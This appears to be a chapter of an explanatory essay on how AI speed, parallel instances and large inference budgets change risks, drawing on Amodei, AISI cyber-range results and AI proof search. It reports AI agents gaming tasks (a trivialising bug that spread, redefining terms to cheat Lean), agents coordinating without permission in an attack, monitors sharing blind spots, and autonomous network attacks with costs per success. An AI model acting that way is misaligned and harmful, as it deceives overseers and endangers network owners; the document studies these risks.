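People worry about speed because an AI could finish something harmful before anyone had time to object. Suppose a supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a problem and respond. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience that delay as about a week, and one running at a million times human speed would experience it as about 19 years. If a legislature took two years to pass a law, the slower mind would have the equivalent of 2,000 years to find ways around it.

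Financial markets have already had a milder version of this problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down sharply within minutes. The programs were much faster than human traders but no cleverer. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software halted trading in one important contract for five seconds. A person could hardly have reacted in time, but people had designed the halt in advance.

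The same approach could work for AI. Developers can program automatic limits, use other AI systems as monitors, or require human approval before an agent does anything irreversible. Requiring approval slows the agent to human speed where mistakes matter most, but it also removes much of the commercial benefit. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses Ultrafast to investigate faults in its own systems, while engineers remain responsible for judgement and deployment. If the model finds a likely fix in seconds and the engineer needs half an hour to check it, managers will be tempted to shorten the check. Speed is therefore most dangerous where competition rewards people for removing these delays.

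### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply a similar concern to whole societies, arguing that AI capable of doing research could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Governments would then have to deal with new weapons, new forms of surveillance and disputes over new resources in quick succession. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days. If it had unfolded ten times as fast, President Kennedy would have had about 31 hours to make the same decisions.

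The argument concerns the total amount of research that AI systems can do, which depends on their number and efficiency as well as their speed, so it does not require a single fast mind. It assumes that AI can take over most of human researchers' work, and that the amount of research done by AI then keeps growing much faster than the human research workforce, which grows by a few per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates imply that effective compute grows faster than the tenfold a year that Genewein and colleagues use.

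They also assume that more research will speed up progress enough, even though discoveries become harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Suppose the pace of progress rises with the square root of research effort, so that progressing ten times faster takes a hundred times the effort. AI could supply that effort two years after matching all human researchers, if its research effort grew tenfold each year. If progress responded much more weakly to effort, the same progress would take more than a decade. The last assumption, that laboratories and factories can keep up, is the weakest part of the argument.

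### Waiting for the physical world

Cells divide, concrete sets and patients recover at their own speed. If waiting takes up a share *w* of a project's time, and thinking takes up the rest, then making the thinking *k* times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, a project that now spends half its time waiting will finish only about twice as fast. If waiting takes up 10% of the time, the speedup is a little under tenfold, and if it takes up 1%, about 91-fold. Doing a century of research in a decade therefore requires that waiting take up no more than about a tenth of the time research now takes.

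Hanson expects the economy of ems to double every few weeks, but thinks their speed alone "should not much increase growth". In his account, growth accelerates mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines. He also expects physical transport across a city to seem very slow to fast ems.

A fast mind could reduce the waiting by planning its experiments better, running many at once or replacing some with simulations. Genewein and colleagues accept that simulations can help, but doubt that they will be precise enough for every question about living organisms, economies or the weather. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the people have to find an alien to mix the chemicals for them before they can act at what they consider a reasonable speed.

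This objection is much stronger for medicine and manufacturing than for mathematics or software, where a computer can often run the next test at once. It also applies less to causing harm than to making progress, since breaking into a computer network, for example, does not require building a factory first.

### Fast but mediocre

A fast mind could also spend its extra centuries of thinking time repeating the same mistakes. Bostrom himself wrote in Edge that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power. Genewein and colleagues have similar doubts about giving one present-day model more and more inference compute.

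One reply is that an ordinary mind can use extra time to take notes, learn new subjects, check its work and try unpromising ideas that a busy person would skip. Human civilisation has achieved a great deal this way with brains that have hardly changed in thousands of years. But it also had many people who disagreed with one another, and each generation brought newcomers who were not attached to the old ideas.

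An isolated emulation would have neither, and it might wear out. Hanson expects emulated minds to become inflexible with experience and have to retire after a few subjective centuries. At a million times human speed, Bostrom's emulation would live through 300 years and reach retirement age in under three hours. Its owner could restart from an earlier, more flexible copy, but that copy would lack what the emulation had learned since. A fast human-level mind would probably be very good at long tasks with clear tests of success, and less reliable at work that depends on original insight.

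### What no amount of computing power can do

Genewein and colleagues start with the physical limits that apply to every superintelligence. No signal travels faster than light, Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite space with finite energy can hold. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Today's computers are far from these limits. A perfectly efficient computer running on the 946 megawatts that Colossus 2 had in September 2026 could erase over 100 million bits for every operation that the site's chips can perform.

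Lack of information is a more immediate obstacle. Measurements have finite precision, and in a system such as the weather, small errors grow until a forecast becomes useless. Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what a mind can learn, since each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. He thinks people fall far short of this limit, and that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might, but it could not confirm the theory from those frames, because Newton's theory predicts almost exactly the same fall and no ordinary webcam could detect the difference. To confirm it, physicists needed observations of Mercury and of starlight passing the sun.

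Logic and mathematics also impose limits. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Other problems can be solved in principle but would take far too long. If every extra item in a puzzle doubles the number of combinations to check, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is roughly a million.

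Such results often concern the worst case, and approximate methods can do well in practice. Genewein and colleagues add that it is not easy to predict from the known limits whether a superintelligence could achieve something specific, such as curing ageing. The limits also do not rule out much ordinary harm. Strong encryption may resist any computer that people could build, but an attacker does not need to break it if an employee gives away the password.

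## The "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

A large data centre could run millions of instances of one model at once, and their number might matter more than the speed of any single instance. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave this idea its best-known description, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the benefits of AI. He returned to it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about AI's dangers that Fortune (2026) covered.

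### Amodei's numbers and five risks

Amodei imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, from biology to writing. It can do anything a person could do through a computer, including directing staff and controlling laboratory equipment, and it can work for days or weeks without supervision. Its owner can reuse the machines that trained it to run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work separately or in teams, and some can be trained further in a speciality. Amodei based the speed on 2024 models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty.

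In the later essay he asks what a national security adviser should make of a country of 50 million such people that appeared in about 2027. All of them are much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, and they take ten cognitive actions in the time that other countries take one. He lists five risks:

1. The country might have hostile aims of its own and try to dominate the world through weapons, hacking, persuasion or manufacturing.
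2. It might obey anyone who hired it, so terrorists could use its experts to cause much more destruction.
3. A dictator or a company might have built it and use it to seize power.
4. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
5. Its inventions might change the world so quickly that societies became unstable.

Only the first risk comes from the AI's own aims. The next two come from the aims of terrorists and dictators, and the economic and indirect risks don't require anyone to have bad aims. Amodei thinks such a country would have a good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but he rejects the claim that it inevitably would. By November 2026 he wanted the law to slow its arrival, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

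The comparison with a country is imperfect. Unlike a real country, which has farms, an army and citizens who disagree, the AI population would depend on a few buildings whose owner could cut the power. It could also grow much faster than a human population. If effective compute rose tenfold a year and the model stayed the same, 50 million instances could become 5 billion in two years.

### How many instances a data centre can run

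To produce one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, since many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. The number of instances is therefore approximately

*N* = *F* × *u* / (2 × *P* × *r*),

where *F* is the peak speed of all the chips together in FLOP per second, *u* is the share of that peak they achieve in practice, *P* is the number of active parameters and *r* is the number of tokens per second that each instance produces.

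A data centre with 200,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 30% of its peak, would perform 6 × 10^19 useful operations per second. A model instance with 10^11 active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second needs 10^13 operations per second, so the data centre could run about 6 million instances. These inputs are illustrative round numbers, and the result depends heavily on them.

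| Case | Instances |
|---|---|
| Original example | 6 million |
| Ten times as many active parameters | 600,000 |
| 500 tokens a second instead of 50 | 600,000 |
| 100,000 tokens of text in view per instance | at most 1.6 million |
| Colossus 2 in late November 2026 (1.48 million H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second), with the original model and speed | 89 million |

The formula counts only arithmetic, but memory is often the tighter limit. In the original example, each chip serves 30 instances and has to store a record of the text each one is working on. If the record takes 100 kilobytes per token, an instance working on 100,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes. The chip rereads that record for every new token, which at 50 tokens a second means reading 500 gigabytes a second. A chip that can read 4,000 gigabytes a second could therefore serve only eight such instances,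 even if reading the model's parameters took no time. Their records would also fill all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory.

Published estimates vary just as widely. *Counting AGIs*, a survey of such calculations, quotes Tom Davidson's forecast of 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AGI exists. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of rapid AI progress, has one company running about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. It equates that speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a person thinks ten words a second. By that standard, an instance writing 50 tokens a second is less than four times as fast as a person, though it writes about 15 times as fast as people speak.

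An instance does not necessarily equal one worker either. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, compared the number of tokens AI systems process in a day with the number a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. They concluded that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only for a narrow set of tasks.

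Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, used prices to estimate that half an hour on an H100 buys the equivalent of an hour of expert labour, again only on tasks that models can already do. At that rate each H100 does the work of two people, so the 1.48 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could replace about 3 million people, a small fraction of the 89 million instances in the table. Prices include the cost of long reasoning, large models and idle chips, which the simple formula leaves out. The first systems to match the best experts may need especially long reasoning. If each of their answers took a hundred times as many tokens, the 6 million instances would do the work of only 60,000.

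### Why the workforce appears at once

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running it takes about two. A cluster that has just trained a model of any size on *D* tokens could therefore use it to process 3*D* tokens in the same time, if the cluster ran equally efficiently.

For example, a company that trains a model on 50 trillion tokens in ninety days could process 150 trillion tokens on the same chips in the next ninety. One instance running at 50 tokens a second would process about 389 million in that time, so the company could run roughly 386,000 instances at once. To run a million, it would need to have trained on about 130 trillion tokens or own more chips than it used for training.

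The example with 6 million instances gives a higher figure because its model is small for its data centre, which could train that model on 10 trillion tokens in about 28 hours. A company would normally train a larger model there. Amodei's "millions" is therefore plausible for all of a company's chips, but high for the cluster that trained its largest model.

Even 386,000 is more workers than most companies ever employ, and the owner would not have to recruit or teach them. Once training ends, operators copy the model to the other chips and start it. They may test the model first, and the chips they use for it can't also serve existing customers or train the next model.

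### What a larger population adds

A company that has trained one AI instance in a new tax code can run as many copies as it has chips for, and stop them when the tax season ends. Genewein and colleagues give the example of the chip industry, which now needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up its traditional rate of progress. Educating those people took decades. An owner of artificial researchers could run twenty times as many within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing more.

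A population can also pursue many ideas at once. Amodei argues that a few major discoveries, such as new ways to edit genes or observe cells, drive much of the progress in biology, and that many of them do not depend on one another. Researchers knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He believes that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The CRISPR example shows that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that adding researchers would help, because a million copies of one model might all overlook the same idea.

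Large organisations of AI systems might also need fewer managers. Human executives can talk to only a few people at a time, so big companies pass information through several layers of management and lose some of it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI executive could talk to every employee. AI agents have already coordinated without permission on a smaller scale, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

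### Work that does not divide

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits what additional workers can do for a single project. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *n* workers and the rest must happen in order, the project goes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

The formula has the same form as the previous section's formula for waiting. Suppose a project would take one instance 1,000 hours, and 950 of those hours of work can be divided among several instances. With 19 instances, the project takes 100 hours, ten times as fast. With a thousand instances it takes just under 51 hours, and with a million just over 50, so the additional 999,000 instances save less than an hour.

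Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had to complete twenty programming subtasks. In one version eighteen were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third sixteen depended on one another. Teams gained the most speed when most subtasks were independent and almost none when the work was most sequential. Even with mostly independent work, the typical speedup was only about 2.2 times, significantly below what the law allows. One of the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not fall significantly short.

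The researchers had assigned the subtasks in advance to keep coordination simple. When agents chose their own, they ran into the usual problems of shared work, such as conflicting changes and time lost to messages. Five agents are weak evidence of how a million would organise themselves, but coordination already took time with only five.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds this overhead to Amdahl's law by replacing *n* with *n* × *E*, where *E* is the efficiency of coordination, between 0 and 1. For the project above, a hundred instances would be about 17 times as fast as one if perfectly coordinated, but only about 7 times as fast at 10% efficiency. Efficiency may also fall as a team grows. Ten workers can form 45 pairs, but 6 million can form about 18 trillion, so they cannot all consult one another. An owner who pays for every instance would stop adding them well before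 the theoretical limit.

Better organisation doesn't help with problems that are sequential by nature. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives simulations of physical systems as an example, because each state depends on the one before. Extra instances can also use up other resources the project needs. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI systems doing AI research would compete with their own experiments for chips. If their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, a laboratory limited by how many experiments it could run would do best not to use them as researchers.

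These limits apply to finishing one project sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's, which concerns doing more work in the same time. A data centre with 6 million instances could assign a hundred to each of 60,000 projects. That would greatly help someone trying to defraud millions of people individually or look for weaknesses in thousands of company networks, but would be of limited use for producing one difficult invention quickly.

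### Shared blind spots

Groups of people often judge better than individuals because their mistakes differ and partly cancel out. Copies of one model had the same training, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Suppose *n* instances each estimate a quantity, each estimate has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

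If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance keeps shrinking as the number of instances grows, but a correlation of only 0.1 keeps the variance from ever falling below σ²/10. Millions of instances would then be no more accurate than ten independent experts.

Different instructions, reading material and specialist training can make copies less alike. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much similar models can gain from working together. Discussion may not help much, since language models tend to agree. Mieczkowski and colleagues warn that agents can reinforce one another's wrong conclusions through mutual flattery.

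Shared errors have some advantages for safety. A fault that testers find in one copy is probably present in all of them, and the developer can fix every copy at once. Copies that all overlook the same weakness in their plans are also easier to stop, if their opponents know about it. But supervisors often use one AI to check another, and a monitor with the same blind spot would approve the mistake.

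Amodei doubts that AI systems could keep each other in check as rival groups of people do. He argues that companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that many systems may derive from a very small number of base models. A fault in training could then affect supposed rivals at the same time.

Whether correlation makes a population more dangerous depends on the kind of harm. If each of a million instances has a one-in-a-million chance of turning harmful on a given day, an average of one per day will do so, whether or not the chances are correlated. If the chances are independent, at least one instance turns harmful on nearly two days in three, but almost all the others remain harmless. With perfect correlation, the whole population turns harmful together about once in 2,700 years.

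Independent faults are worse when one instance can do enormous damage alone, for example by helping someone release a pathogen, but correlated faults are the greater danger if the harm requires many instances, as taking over a country would. The figure of 2,700 years is reassuring only because the example assumes such a small daily chance. A change in circumstances that every copy encountered at once could raise that chance for all of them.

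Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. But some agents objected, reported the cheating to the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The experimenters thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or get human help.

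### Cheap cognitive work

Genewein and colleagues call the economic side of this arithmetic "Cognitive Industrialization". If the cost of a fixed AI task falls by three-quarters each year, a company can run four times as many instances each year for the same money. Even if models never became more capable, cognitive work that AI can already do would become a commodity, as cloth did when factories replaced hand looms. One of their examples is translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

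Recent prices have fallen faster than that. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 5 and 13 per year. Part of this drop comes from competition among sellers, so the underlying cost has probably fallen less. Some work may stay expensive because it needs the newest and largest models. In computer security, for example, cheaper AI helps both attackers and defenders, who may respond by buying more.

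Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He accepts that workers have adapted to new machines before. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and most of their descendants found other work. But he expects AI to learn the new jobs as well, and to affect similar professions at the same time. A graduate who cannot find a job in finance might ordinarily try consulting or law, which require similar abilities, but AI could be replacing beginners in all three.

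There was little evidence on jobs when Amodei made this argument. He agreed in January 2026 that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, so he based his forecast on the progress of the models rather than on employment figures. Milkweed's estimate helps explain why any effect would have been small. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2024 could have replaced at most about 8 million people, compared with roughly a billion knowledge workers. But if the stock of chips grew 3.3 times a year, it could match that billion in about four years, on the tasks that AI can do and with every chip assigned to them.

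Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that people can gain from trade even with a partner who is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, the small cost of dealing with a person could exceed the benefit. Even if trade continued, it would not guarantee a decent wage. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 for about $6 an hour per H100-equivalent. By Milkweed's estimate, half an hour of that computing time replaces an hour of expert work, so a person competing directly with the machine could charge only about $3 an hour.

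Job losses would also weaken people's influence as workers and taxpayers. Amodei argues that democracy depends partly on the economy needing the population as a whole. If a few AI companies earned most of the income, their owners could gain great influence over governments without breaking any law. He favours progressive taxation and would consider a specific tax on AI companies, but governments would have to introduce such taxes while those companies were already growing richer and more powerful.

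## A simulated network attack with larger and larger token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how far an AI agent can carry an attack without human help. AISI records each agent's progress as it uses more tokens, which shows how much the extra inference compute helps.

### What the simulation contains

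Security specialists call a practice network of this kind a cyber range. The agent starts with access to the network and has to progress from initial reconnaissance to full control. The designers made sure that at least one route exists. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the route as 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

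A step is a milestone, such as gaining access to another part of the network, and agents get credit for each one they reach even if they never finish the attack. Some steps may be much harder than others, so an agent that completes 16 has not necessarily done half the work. AISI also has shorter tasks that each test one or a few skills in isolation.

### How a finished model uses extra tokens

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it needs more tokens to work through a harder problem. It can write out several options, compare them and check its assumptions before it acts.

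Extra tokens also let an agent recover from mistakes. If a command fails, the agent can read the error message and try something else, but a small budget might run out after a few such failures. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting models submit more than one answer raised their scores by between 6 and 17 percentage points on five tests outside security. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 25 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they did not. An agent attacking a network gets similar feedback, because it can usually see whether an action has given it access.

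Long tasks also require notes, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments, the model replaced the earlier part of the text with a summary when the total passed 130,000 tokens. If a summary leaves out a failed approach, the model may waste time trying it again.

The budget covers everything the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with 100,000 tokens in its context each time therefore uses 100 million tokens, though it may write only a small fraction of them.

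### Results on The Last Ones

AISI let the leading models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 and became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

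Ten attempts are too few to compare the two checkpoints precisely. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of at least three would appear by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier one had never completed it, so the newer one probably is better.

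McFadyen and colleagues examined whether the curves for five models had flattened by 100 million tokens. They called a curve flat if, at its growth rate between 50 and 100 million tokens, ten times the tokens would add less than one percentage point, or about a third of a step. GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had stopped, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The newer Mythos checkpoint had also levelled off, but at a high average. This may be partly because attempts that had completed all 32 steps could not improve. AISI had found that the earlier checkpoint was still improving at the limit.

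### Better models and larger budgets

Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint had the same token limit, so the difference of six steps came from the model. The budget also mattered, because no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. With a limit of 10 million, even Mythos Preview would not have finished.

The same threshold affects how an attacker should divide a fixed token budget. One attempt of 100 million tokens had a reasonable chance of success, but ten attempts of 10 million each would all have failed. McFadyen and colleagues found a milder effect on command-line tasks, where ten short attempts beat one long one only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. The newest models generally gained least from splitting the budget.

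AISI's shorter tasks make it easier to separate the two effects. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6× |
| The most capable models | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7× |
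| Gain from the better model | 3× | 3.5× | 21× for both together |

In this comparison, using twenty times as many tokens helped more than using a better model, and the better model gained slightly more from the extra tokens. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the collection takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

More tokens don't help with everything. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million improved scores by only about 0.3 points. AISI thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can in programming and hacking.

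### What an attempt costs

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts at its shorter tasks, each limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average. The most expensive cost less than $60. At the same price per token, an attempt with 100 million tokens would cost less than $120, though newer models may be more expensive.

Each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, each further 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens. At $10 per 50 million tokens, an attempt with a 55% chance of success would use 1.25 billion tokens and cost $250, and one with an 80% chance would use about 31 billion and cost more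 than $6,000.

An attacker cares more about the cost of a success than the cost of an attempt. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on this research, calculates the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If each attempt cost $100, a model that succeeded three times in ten would cost $333 per success, and one that succeeded six times in ten would cost $167. Raising the token limit lowers the cost per success at first, but eventually the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

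### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a much harder range, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the range and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

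Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra attempt took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, while GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra solved a harder problem with fewer tokens than AISI had allowed on The Last Ones, which suggests that the gain came from a better model rather than a larger budget. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports this conclusion, because GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token. But even GPT-6.2 Astra needed a lot of compute. The limit of 2.5 million tokens that AISI uses for some of its shorter tasks would have stopped a typical attempt after about 3% of the tokens it needed.

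The range was easier than a real network in several ways. A configuration error gave the models more access than AISI had intended, one important Windows protection was off, and nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for this network, where larger budgets or better tools might have helped the models further, but it does not show that they would do at least as well against a network with a security team.

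### Testing at too small a budget

A developer that tests a model with a small budget may conclude that it is safe to release, and a customer with more money may then find that it is not. In AISI's example, the rise from 5% to 30% could change a risk assessment. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, advises that a plain score is enough only if extra spending hardly changes it. Otherwise, the measure has to take spending into account.

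The token budget also changes how fast AI appears to improve. AISI found that the trend in time horizons for the best models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. It still uses the smaller limit for some comparisons, because older models were tested with that limit and the newest ones would succeed too often with a larger one for AISI to calculate their time horizons.

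Testing at a budget that attackers can afford today may not be enough either. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls fivefold or more each year. At the fivefold rate, an attack that costs $10,000 now would cost $400 in two years. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. On AISI's shorter tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. That comparison used only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so it may not show how the models compare at larger budgets. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models could be comparable in ability to the Astra models in 2027.

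At $168 an attempt, money is not much of an obstacle to attacking one company. The attacker would still need a model without effective safeguards and usually a way into the network. Large budgets matter more for attacking many targets at once. Ten thousand attempts at that price would cost about $1.7 million, which a government or a large criminal group could afford.

### Attack and defence

Neither Zero Energy nor The Last Ones had human defenders, and agents on The Last Ones faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real attack, a failed first attempt might alert the company and make later attempts harder. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security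 team. It adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AI agents have also broken into real systems, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Defenders can buy compute too. AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, and every model found something worth fixing. AISI expects larger token budgets could uncover more. But one basic commercial alarm system did not flag any of the agents' activity, so companies cannot assume that their existing tools will detect an AI attacker.

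A company that tests its own network can give the model full access and repeat the search as often as it likes. Its disadvantage is that an attacker may need only one weakness that the company has missed. Suppose a network has ten weaknesses, any of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker's AI has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the company has independently found and fixed each weakness with a probability of 90%, the attacker's chance of getting in is

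1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.1)^10 ≈ 40%.

The company would have to raise its own probability to 99% to reduce the attacker's chance to about 5%. In practice, the two searches would not be independent. If both sides used the same model and similar budgets, they would tend to find the same weaknesses, which favours a company that searches first.

An organisation also has to make the repairs in time. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours rather than days, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Extra compute can speed up the search for weaknesses, but someone may still have to test each repair and interrupt a service to install it. The NCSC also recommends taking offline any old systems that nobody can properly repair or monitor, which is difficult for a hospital that depends on one every day.

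## Mathematical proofs found with large computing budgets

In 2026, AI systems settled several mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Some solutions cost a few hundred dollars in inference compute, and at least one cost millions. Mathematics suits this kind of spending because a computer can check a finished proof, so the system's owner can pay for many attempts and discard the failures.

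### Search with a checker

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt. If it makes *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one correct proof. The attempts can run in parallel, so with enough chips they take no longer than one attempt. But on average only three of the 300 proofs would be correct, and without an automatic checker, someone would have to read all 300 to find them.

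Real attempts are not independent, because copies of one model share blind spots. Problems also differ in difficulty. If a model always solved one problem in a hundred and never solved the other 99, its average success rate would be 1%, but 300 attempts at each problem would still solve only 1%. Using the average rate in the formula therefore gives an upper limit. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) describes a database of AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026 the success rate was 1–2%, and most successes were on easier problems.

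### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from definitions, accepted axioms and earlier results. Many of those results come from Mathlib, a shared library of theorems. If the kernel accepts a proof, readers do not have to trust whoever wrote it.

Anyone relying on a Lean proof must check that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. An AI could cheat by redefining a term so that a hard conjecture becomes trivial. A program called Comparator guards against this by requiring the statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. Lean may contain bugs, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) predicts that it will very rarely accept a false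 proof.

Translating a proof into Lean can take more work than finding it. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean. The paper could cite a deep theorem, but Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, did not contain it, so the Lean version had to include a proof of it.

Lean also cannot check whether an idea is new. OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in August 2026. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

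### FrontierMath Erdős

The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many there were or what they cost.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to measure the success rate properly. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures he considered most difficult and interesting among those still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture. An attempt ended when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours, and a solution counted only if Comparator accepted it.

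GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none. Astra also solved a third problem in the same run for $405, but the researchers did not count this solution. They had underestimated Astra's price, which OpenAI had not yet published, so its attempts ran longer than they had intended.

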